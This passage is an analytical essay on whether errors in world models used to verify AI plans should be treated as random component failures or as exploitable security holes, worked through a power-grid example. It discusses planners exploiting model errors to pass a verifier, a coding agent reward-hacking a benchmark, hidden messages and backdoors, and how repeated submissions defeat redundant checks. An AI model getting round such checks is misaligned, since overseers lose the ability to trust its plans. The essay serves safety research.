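# Errors in World Models Used to Verify AI Plans: Component Failures or Security Vulnerabilities?

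## How plans are checked against a world model

A world model describes some part of the world and predicts what a given action would cause. It can be a set of equations, a hand-written simulator, or a neural network trained on past data. Engineers have long used such models to test a bridge or an aircraft controller before anyone depends on it. In some proposals for safe AI, an AI system may suggest plans, but a plan takes effect only after a separate procedure has checked the consequences the model predicts and found them acceptable.

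The world model will contain errors, and some of them will cause bad plans to pass the check. Researchers disagree about how to reason about these errors. On the component-failure view, an error is like a fault in a machine part, which occurs at a rate that engineers can estimate and combine with other rates. On the vulnerability view, an error is like a security hole in software, and one should assume that an intelligent system will find and use any error it can reach. The choice between these views affects how accurate the model has to be and what would count as evidence that it is accurate enough.

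### The parts of the design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description of the design, which has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model predicts what a plan would do. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the plan meets the specification according to the model, and produces a result that other people can audit, ideally a proof. In this design, the AI system that proposes the plans (the plan generator, or planner) can be built in almost any way, and nobody has to understand its internals, as long as its output reaches the world only through the verifier.

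A verifier uses a world model because safety depends on outcomes. Without one, it can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could check that a system never sends more than one command a minute, but not that it never causes a blackout, because that also depends on the grid.

An appendix to the paper makes the design exact. Let $S$ be the set of world states, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. A policy $\pi$ takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action; a single plan is a simple case. A world model is a function

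$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. A set can represent uncertainty that nobody can quantify with a definite probability. The specification $\psi$ assigns each pair $(\pi, m)$ a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

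This definition doesn't refer to the actual world, whose true dynamics we can write as $w$. The verifier establishes something about $\psi(\pi, m)$, but the people affected by the results care about $\psi(\pi, w)$. Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". Even at level 9 of their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, where a verifier may prove that the probability of failure is zero, that probability is relative to the model. To connect the two quantities, they add a condition that the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the safe side. The proof assumes this condition, so someone has to justify it by other means.

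Work on the design continues in a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme is building tools with which fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs it. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people will need to audit those most carefully.

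### An example: switching plans for a power grid

Suppose an AI system proposes switching plans for an electricity grid. Each plan sets out which lines to disconnect over the next hour and how to connect the rest at each substation. Disconnecting a line pushes its current onto others, and every line overheats above its thermal limit. The world model predicts the load on each line from the plan and a demand forecast. The specification requires every line to stay within its limit. The verifier compares the predictions with the limits and accepts or rejects the plan.

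Suppose, to use invented figures, that one candidate plan in ten passes the check, and one in a million passes but overloads a line when the operators carry it out. On average, the verifier then accepts 100,000 of every million candidates, and one of those is bad. An operator who picked at random from the accepted plans would have a one in 100,000 chance of picking a bad one.

Existing research uses a similar set-up. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that compares candidate switching actions in a forward simulation of the grid. It measures each line's loading as current divided by thermal limit, and in its benchmark a line disconnects immediately if its loading passes a hard threshold above 1. The controller uses the simulation to choose between actions, so the model is used both to search for a plan and to check the result.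 ARIA still names grid balancing among its target domains, although it has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its demonstrations towards cybersecurity.

### Six levels of world model

World models differ a great deal in how far anyone can inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- **Level 0:** no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
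- **Level 1:** a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- **Level 2:** a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed.
- **Level 3:** one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.
- **Level 4:** models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
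- **Level 5:** no world model again, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A grid model that engineers have checked equation by equation would be at about level 3. One system can also mix levels, with stronger models for its machinery and weaker ones for the people around it. The errors that remain differ by level. An expert can read the assumptions of a level 3 model, which nobody can even list for a level 1 simulator, but may easily miss any that nobody wrote down. Level 4 deals with mistakes about the laws of physics, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with perfect laws, facts about initial conditions would still have to be found out. For example, engineers can't use the equations for current in a wire to work out whether a tree has grown up under it.

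To the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough to check plans, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Those replies seem fair. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This supports their case less than it seems to, because it shows that the planner might have an accurate model, while the check depends on the verifier's model. If the planner's model is better, the planner may be able to tell where the verifier's is wrong.

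### Which errors matter

An error in the world model can make the verifier wrong about a plan in two ways. In a false rejection, the model predicts an overload that would never happen, and the verifier rejects a good plan. The operator loses whatever the plan would have saved, but there is no other harm as long as the grid can safely stay as it is. When a line is already near its limit, doing nothing is also dangerous, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller for situations like this. The more dangerous error is a false accept, in which a plan passes the check but violates the specification in reality.

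Software engineers have the same problem with programs that pass their tests. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, trace what they call false acceptance to three gaps. An evaluation gap means that the checker missed a violation that the model itself allows for. A requirement gap is a difference between the written requirements and what people wanted, and a model gap is a difference between the modelled environment and the real one. A sound formal proof closes the evaluation gap but not the other two. The dispute over world models concerns the model gap. Krentsel and colleagues also note that a false acceptance may cause no harm, since the condition that would expose it may never arise. For example, a bad switching plan might overload its line only on the hottest afternoons.

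Model errors also differ in kind. In the simplest case, the model has the right variables but a wrong number, such as a line resistance that is three per cent too low, and predicts slightly too little heating. A safety margin will usually cover this if engineers know roughly how wrong the number could be. A missing variable is harder to deal with because there is no number to put a margin on. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's findings on the blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal. The panel concluded that many factors had interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generators disconnecting. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel called the system's inability to control overvoltage a "key" factor. The blackout was not a failure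 of plan checking, but it shows what a model of line loads alone would miss, because such a model has no variable for voltage. If a plan raised the voltage enough to trip generators, power would shift onto lines that the model had shown as lightly loaded. More precise figures for those lines would not correct the prediction.

The world model can also omit an entire causal pathway. For instance, a switching plan might change local electricity prices, which would change the demand that the model holds fixed.

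A model with this kind of gap can do very well in tests. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, built a simulated cart that moves along a line with a wall across it, and a model of the cart that was exactly right except that it left out the wall. A small reward lay to the left, and a larger one lay to the right, behind the wall. The acceptance test compared the model with random runs of the simulated cart, which seldom reached the wall. In the setting where contact was rarest, only 0.24 per cent of runs touched the wall, so a test of a hundred runs would miss it about 79 per cent of the time. A planner using the accepted model drove the cart right and ended up pinned against the wall in every episode.

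### Chance, selection and manipulation

The random test runs and the planner had very different odds of hitting the wall, even though the model and the wall were the same, so it matters how a system encounters an error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, classifies problems by whether someone caused them on purpose.

Some failures involve no attacker and come from too little data, changed conditions or a biased model. A grid operator encounters these by chance, when an ordinary plan depends on something the model gets wrong. Other failures are caused by attacks, which Wang and colleagues discuss only under a stated threat model, an account of what the opponent wants, knows and can do. In one attack they describe, a rider is added to the opening of a training video but not to the footage that follows, so the model learns to drop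 a visible rider from its forecasts. On the grid, an equivalent attack would be to feed the model false load readings.

Selection by optimisation fits awkwardly between these. A planner that scores many candidates in the model and keeps the highest-scoring one will favour both good plans and plans that the model overrates. If the model underestimates the heating of one line, plans that rely on that line will look better than they are and rank too high. This is model exploitation, where a planner does well in the model because of its errors and badly in reality. Because it requires no malice, Wang and colleagues class it among the failures without an attacker.

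Krentsel and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from mere false acceptance in a way that is more useful for the present question. A timing bug that happens to slip past the tests is only a false acceptance. If a coding agent removes the locks from a program to make it faster, and so creates a timing bug that the tests cannot expose, they call it reward hacking. The bug could be the same in both programs, but the search selected the second program's bug because removing the locks improved its score. They also report a real case in which an agent told to speed up a data store passed every correctness test and got a sixfold gain by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them.

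The one-in-a-million figure for the grid is therefore the share of bad plans among candidates from one particular source. A planner that searches harder, or for something else, has a different figure. A planner whose goal was an overload would fit neither of the survey's headings well, because it would be hostile but would only need to use an existing error.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

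Computer security has an old pair of names for this contrast, Murphy's computer and Satan's computer. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham asked why cryptographic protocols of two to five messages were repeatedly found to be broken, in one case seventeen years after publication. They answered that the designer faces an opponent who controls the network, which then behaves like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". This is Satan's computer, while programming Murphy's is the everyday task in which things go wrong without malice. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, wrote that a reliable program has to survive random errors and mistakes, whereas a secure one has to survive an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail as badly as possible.

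One of Anderson and Needham's examples is a prepayment electricity meter whose designers protected the amount of money encoded on each token but forgot to protect the tariff code. A token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour would keep a meter running almost forever. Random damage would hardly ever have produced such a token, but somebody who wanted free power could make as many as they liked.

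The component-failure view treats the world model as part of Murphy's computer, where faults occur by chance. An accepted switching plan then has a one in 100,000 chance of being bad, and the operator asks whether that is low enough. On the vulnerability view, the planner makes it Satan's computer, where an opponent causes the faults, and the operator should expect an accepted plan to be bad. The analogy is inexact because Anderson and Needham's opponent tampers with messages, whereas a planner can leave the world model untouched and only choose which plans to submit.

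Ammann, an advocate of guaranteed safe AI, draws on both views in her 2025 reply to critics. She called the approach "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI" and described its aim as a "high security containment solution" for such a system. ASL-4 is the rung of Anthropic's capability scale that begins at roughly human level. She wants monitors that compare the model's predictions with incoming data and hand over to a simpler controller when they diverge, as an engineer would do for a part that may fail. But she also suggests that the verifier demand a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one, a precaution that would be unnecessary against random faults. The AI could then only supply that answer or decline, so it could not pass on a hidden message by choosing among several correct answers.

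The 2024 paper is mixed in the same way. One of its examples, the translation of computer code, includes a threat model in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a strong optimiser works against it. That warning is about the specification, whereas their worked example assumes that the world model has a small probability of error at each step.

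## Model errors as component failures with a rate

The worked example in the 2024 paper, a single footnote, treats a world model the way safety engineers treat a pump or a valve. These engineers define what counts as a failure, estimate how often it happens, combine that rate with the rates of everything else that could go wrong, and compare the total with the risk they will tolerate.

### From one failure to a tolerated risk

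In the grid example, the relevant failure is a false accept, which occurs in one of every 100,000 accepted plans under the invented figures used earlier. Operators who carry out one plan an hour carry out 8,760 a year, so they should expect a false accept to cause an overload about once every eleven years.

Other things can also overload a line, and engineers combine the causes in a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. If any one of several causes is enough (an OR gate), the probability of the event is at most the sum of their probabilities, and very close to the sum when all of them are small. If several causes must occur together (an AND gate), their probabilities multiply, as long as the causes are independent.

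Suppose that operators also make a mistake in carrying out three plans in 100,000, and that each mistake overloads a line. Adding the rates of the two causes gives four overloads per 100,000 plans, or about one every three years. An overload damages the line only if the protective relay that should disconnect it also fails. If the relay fails one time in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives four damaged lines per 100 million plans, or about one every 2,850 years.

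The engineers then compare this figure with a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set such limits with a societal risk curve, which gives a tolerated yearly frequency for accidents of each size. If the limit for a damaged line were once in 1,000 years, this grid would meet it, and the rate of false accepts could rise from one in 100,000 to about eight in 100,000 before the total went over the limit. The engineers could use that margin to buy either a cheaper world model or a cheaper relay.

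### The chance of staying safe for n steps

A plan may have many steps, and the model can be wrong at any of them. The footnote deals with a specification that covers $n$ steps and a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. If the verifier proves that a plan satisfies the specification relative to the model, then we should believe that the plan will satisfy it in reality with probability at least

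$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

The proof covers every case in which the world behaves as the model allows, so a violation needs at least one step at which the model is wrong. The model gets through the first step without an error with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If it does, it gets through the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and so on, and multiplying these gives the bound. For $\epsilon = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$,

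$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

A model that is right on 9,999 out of 10,000 steps could still have nearly a one in ten chance of being wrong somewhere in a thousand-step plan. The chance of a violation may be lower, because many errors do no harm.

Multiplying in this way is correct if $\epsilon$ limits the chance of an error at each step given that no error has happened so far. Engineers may know less than that. They may know only that each step, taken by itself, goes wrong at most once in 10,000 runs, and have no idea how errors at different steps are related. In that case they can use a looser bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any error is at most $n\epsilon$, and the plan stays safe with probability at least

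$$1 - n\epsilon = 0.9.$$

This bound holds even if the errors are not independent. It describes the worst case, in which no run contains more than one error and the errors spoil a tenth of the runs. At the other extreme, all the errors fall in the same one run in 10,000, and the plan stays safe with probability 0.9999. Clustering therefore makes a long plan safer, because the first error in a run may already be fatal and later ones add little harm.

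Both bounds weaken quickly as plans get longer. At 10,000 steps, $(1-\epsilon)^n$ is about 0.37 and $1-n\epsilon$ is zero, which gives the operator no assurance. Engineers can also use the bounds to set an error budget. To be 99 per cent sure of a thousand-step plan by the looser bound, they need a model that is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps.

### What the rate depends on

Like the one-in-a-million figure for the grid, $\epsilon$ holds only for plans from a particular source. If the operator switches to a planner that proposes unusual substation connections more often, the error rate can change even though the world model is unchanged.

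The tests also have to resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only in the same conditions, and other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The researchers advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, since powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations.

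Finally, the errors must be unrelated to how plans are chosen. This condition failed for the simulated cart, whose planner sent it straight toward the wall that the model left out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar case in which people did the searching. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues use these problems to argue that testing alone cannot give strong guarantees, and that developers need world models and proofs. This seems right, but it does not remove the problem from their own footnote, because engineers still need a value for $\epsilon$. If they estimate it from test runs, the three conditions apply to that estimate too, however rigorous the proof is. When an opponent picks the plans, the formula is safe to use only if $\epsilon$ also covers the worst plan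 the opponent can reach.

### Two models instead of one

Engineers who cannot make a part reliable enough often install two. In their account of fault trees, Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most $1/n$, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. They suggest that a car might use separate sensors to detect objects, or that developers might use several different models to detect malicious inputs.

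The operator could apply the same idea to world models by building two and requiring both to approve every plan. If each model wrongly passes one bad plan in 1,000 and their failures are independent, only one bad plan in a million gets past both. Making a single model that reliable would probably be much harder than building a second one.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, even for machinery. Several safeguards can fail together for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The nuclear industry has done the most to measure such failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the industry's first guideline on modelling them to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

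The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor method. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it in a handbook for its risk analysts, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The method splits a component's total failure probability $Q$ into a part that affects only that component and a part that takes out the whole group:

$$Q = (1-\beta)Q + \beta Q.$$

Two components then both fail with probability of about

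$$\big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2 + \beta Q.$$

With $Q = 1/1{,}000$ and a tenth of failures shared ($\beta = 0.1$), the squared term is less than one in a million and the shared term is one in 10,000. The pair is about a hundred times more likely to fail than it would be if the models' failures were independent. Almost all of the risk comes from the shared term, so making the models' separate errors rarer would hardly help.

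Nor would a third model help under this method, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. The NRC notes that American plants have mostly moved to the Multiple Greek Letter model, which allows a cause to affect some components and spare others. It adds a second number, $\gamma$, for the chance that a cause which has already disabled two components also disables a third. All three components fail with probability

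$$\big((1-\beta)Q\big)^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}(1-\beta)Q\cdot\beta(1-\gamma)Q + \beta\gamma Q.$$

The terms represent three separate failures, one separate failure plus a shared cause of the other two, and a single cause shared by all three. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and the other figures as before, the total is about one in 20,000. Adding a third model therefore halves the risk, whereas if the failures were independent, the risk would be one in a billion.

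Nuclear engineers can estimate these numbers because they have records. The NRC's database contains 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021. In a preliminary review, only about a tenth of them involved similar components in different reactor units, so separation seems to reduce shared failures. They still occur, even in equipment that looks quite different. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pump packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one feedwater system. The designers had varied the power source, but both types of pump used packing.

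Two world models could easily share a source of error, even if different teams wrote them in different languages. Both might use the same demand forecast, or both might leave out voltage. If both left out voltage, they would give the same wrong answer about plans for which voltage matters.

### Programs written separately that fail together

Errors in world models are closer to mistakes in software than to hardware wearing out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* states that it is reasonable to assume independent failures for hardware that physically wears out, but that this does not immediately follow for design faults. The best-known test of the independence assumption for software dates from 1986.

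In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, separately write the same program. It read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs, compared the 241 results from each run with those of a reference program, and counted any difference as a failure.

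Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. The program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which can be done by checking whether the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had been hardest.

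Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the multi-version method, and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had used a process close to the one the critics favoured and had also found that failures were not independent. They added that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical bugs is not enough to establish independence.

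Redundancy still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 0.004%, about a seventeenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, so the actual rate was some forty times higher. Knight and Leveson drew limited conclusions because they had tested only one small problem. They thought that more versions might still achieve the required reliability if engineers allowed for coincident errors in their calculations.

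AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. Most of the failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

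The table compares how much voting helped in three experiments. The figures are average failures per million inputs.

| Programmers | One program | Three programs voting | Improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Students, 1986 | 700 | 40 | about 17 times |
| NASA-led study | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| AI coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | about 3 times |

The AI agents gained the least from voting. This result is tentative because 27 of their 48 programs never failed, and the average depends heavily on one family of mistakes. But different AI models learn from much of the same material, so they could plausibly share more errors than students do.

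A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24 per cent. The twelve models were mostly small or fairly old, so newer ones may differ.

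Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Their overlap score, which is zero when failures coincide only by chance, averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The score rose partly because it grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Converted to correlations, the scores rise only from roughly 0.7 to roughly 0.8, but this still suggests that programs' mistakes are most alike where the problem is hardest.

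None of these experiments used world models, and a grid operator can't use them to choose a value for $\beta$. But they make it hard to justify setting $\beta$ to zero. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

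### Shared failure modes among AI safety techniques

A world-model check would probably be one of several safeguards around an AI system, and the others may share weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

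Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as AI systems learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all fit easily into how companies train models today, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One of these conditions, in which a system generalises dangerously from its safety training, affects every technique except Scientist AI, a proposal for an AI that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals.

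Some combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering identifies and alters concepts inside a network. In the paper's table, the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on using them together.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. For one technique, iterated amplification, the table lists deception and collusion as no threat, but the text says they may be. More importantly, two techniques vulnerable to the same condition need not fail at the same time, so nobody can derive a value of $\beta$ from the table. It is more useful as a list of possible common causes to check before multiplying failure rates.

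### Why passing both models selects for shared errors

Requiring two world models to agree makes shared errors a much larger proportion of the errors that get through. In the earlier figures, each model wrongly passes one in 1,000 bad plans, and a tenth of those failures are shared. Out of a million bad plans, the first model passes 1,000, of which 100 exploit an error that the second model shares. The second model passes those 100 and catches nearly all of the other 900, so about 101 bad plans survive both checks. Shared errors account for about 99 per cent of these, compared with 10 per cent of the bad plans that pass one model.

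This happens even if the plans are random. If a planner keeps submitting variants until one passes, it will need about 10,000 bad candidates on average to get one past both models, rather than the million it would need if the models' errors were independent. A fast planner may get through 10,000 candidates in an ordinary search. A planner that learns from rejections could need even fewer, because each rejection steers it away from errors that only one model makes.

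Optimisation may also push plans towards cases where models make the most similar mistakes. A planner trying to get the most out of the grid will tend to propose plans that load the lines almost to their limits. If world models behave like the programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested, their errors will overlap more on such plans than on everyday ones. These experiments did not check this for world models, so it remains a guess, but it is a reason not to estimate $\beta$ from everyday plans alone.

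A second model is still worth having, since it blocks every plan that relies on an error only the first one makes. To get more from it, engineers would have to look for causes of error that the two models share. Knight and Leveson recommended this for software, noting that hardware designers analyse how redundant parts could fail together and then change the design. For the grid, engineers might give the second model its own demand forecast and a variable for voltage, which would do more good than having another team rewrite the same equations.

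### The case for estimating rates

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to treat model errors as component failures. One is that it forces people to state their assumptions. An engineer who writes $\epsilon = 1/10{,}000$ must be able to explain which plans the figure covers and where it came from, and a critic can dispute either. The same goes for $\beta$. Someone who says only that the model is accurate, or that a second model provides a backup, gives a critic much less to dispute.

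The method also helps people decide where to focus their effort. In the first grid example, operators' mistakes caused three times as many overloads as false accepts did, so better training for operators might have prevented more overloads than a better world model. In the example with two models, nearly all the risk came from shared errors. Both facts would be hard to notice without at least rough numbers for each cause. No world model will be perfect, so an operator choosing between two designs needs some way to compare them.

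Engineering also has a good record with quantified safety. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. They credit a deeper theoretical understanding, so the example is evidence for the value of good models at least as much as for the value of counting failures. The nuclear industry's experience is perhaps more relevant. Its engineers had assumed that redundant parts failed independently. When they found that these parts failed together, they collected records of such failures and used them to correct their calculations without giving up the method.

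Those engineers had decades of data on pumps and valves that changed little from year to year. Software has fewer such records, though *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software in digital control systems. With a world model, the operator would need to re-estimate both $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ whenever developers changed the planner, and possibly whenever the planner learned something new about the checks.

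## Model errors as weaknesses that a search can find

A failure rate describes plans that nobody selected for their mistakes. On the vulnerability view, a failure rate is the wrong place to start, because a planner may well favour mistaken plans, intentionally or not. An engineer who takes this view asks how a bad plan could pass the check, and assumes that the planner will find any way within its reach.

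### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) illustrated this way of thinking with a toy ant farm. The box came with a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the company then posted a tube of live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anybody whose address he wrote down. He thought good engineers ask how to make things work, while security professionals ask how to make them fail.

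Several readers of Schneier's essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, agreed but said that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, whereas security professionals study failures caused by an intelligent opponent. Cahalan added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because natural failures can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones. That seems right for a grid whose plans come from a few human engineers, but less clearly so when the plans come from a system that can try millions of them.

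Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the difference in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. His example is a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs, of which $10^{100}$ make it misbehave. A computer that tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understood the program might be able to work one out. Yudkowsky thought optimisation mattered more here than hostility, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a program into states its designers never imagined.

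He also divided the security mindset into an easier and a harder part. The easier part, which he called "ordinary paranoia", is to imagine attacks and block them. A programmer worried about a stolen password file might encrypt the file, hide the key elsewhere on the disk, encrypt that key too, and so on up to seven keys. The later keys add little, because an attacker who has found the first two can probably read the whole disk. This is a common-cause failure like those nuclear engineers measure.

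The harder part is to make the system's safety depend on fewer assumptions. The computer can store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that nobody can practically unscramble. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still has no password to type in, so the design no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky accepted extra layers of defence, but he wanted them behind a main defence that was supposed to be enough by itself.

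On the grid, engineers practicing ordinary paranoia might find that the world model underestimates the heating of one line and add a rule that rejects plans loading that line heavily. When they find the next mistake, they add another rule. To depend on fewer assumptions, they could let the planner choose only among configurations that operators have already run on the real grid at similar loads. The check would then rely much less on the heating equations, but the planner could no longer propose anything new. MIRI's dialogue recommends the same approach for AI systems in general, which is to let them use only methods that an operator has approved, rather than any method that nobody thought to ban.

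Yudkowsky's strictest rule is that an AI system should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. The design that Dalrymple and colleagues describe does not meet this rule by itself, because it permits a planner that searches for an overload and relies on the verifier to reject any plan that planner finds.

### The argument that only proof is enough

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply the security mindset in its most extreme form. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and will exploit it if the AI is malicious or controlled by a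 malicious person. They conclude that humanity needs technology for which safety proofs exist.

They add that an opponent can manufacture or manipulate other kinds of evidence. Nobody can fake a valid proof, however, and checking one is easy. The proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python. They would therefore let AI systems write programs and proofs, but not the checker. They also quote a result that any training that makes a language model's unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts. That result conflicts with the idea of an error budget, in which making a failure rarer counts as making the system safer.

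The first step of the argument is sound for a program running on a known machine, because a checker could in principle visit every state the program can reach and either find a violation or prove that there is none. The next step, that an attacker will find any flaw that exists, is weaker. Some 256-bit key opens a given digital lock, but a burglar has almost no chance of guessing it. Cryptographers, whose methods Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, usually prove only that an attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of success, and even that proof often assumes that some mathematical problem is hard.

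A flaw that is hard to find is still dangerous if an attacker already knows where it is. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an attacker could give an AI model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Testers could then search for years and find nothing, while the attacker could use the backdoor at any time.

The argument has a larger gap for the physical world, where the world model supplies the axioms. If a plan has no safety proof, the model allows a violation, but that violation may be impossible on the real grid. The real grid may also allow a violation that a proof rules out in the model. For example, a proof about line loads can be valid in a model with no variable for voltage. If a powerful AI will find any flaw, it will presumably find this omission too, and the proof gives no protection against it.

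Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this difficulty, since their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the errors engineers make when approximating a physical system as a computation. Their argument therefore supports the vulnerability view better than it supports proof as the remedy. It also leaves out how hard the AI would have to search, which greatly affects the result.

### How the odds change with search

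In the grid example, a share $p$ of one in a million candidate plans are false accepts. A single candidate drawn at random is something else with probability $1-p$. If a planner draws $N$ candidates independently, none of them is a false accept with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one is a false accept is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

The probability that the candidates include at least one bad plan that the verifier would accept is about 0.001 for a thousand candidates, 0.63 for a million and 0.99995 for ten million. On average, ten million candidates will include ten such plans.

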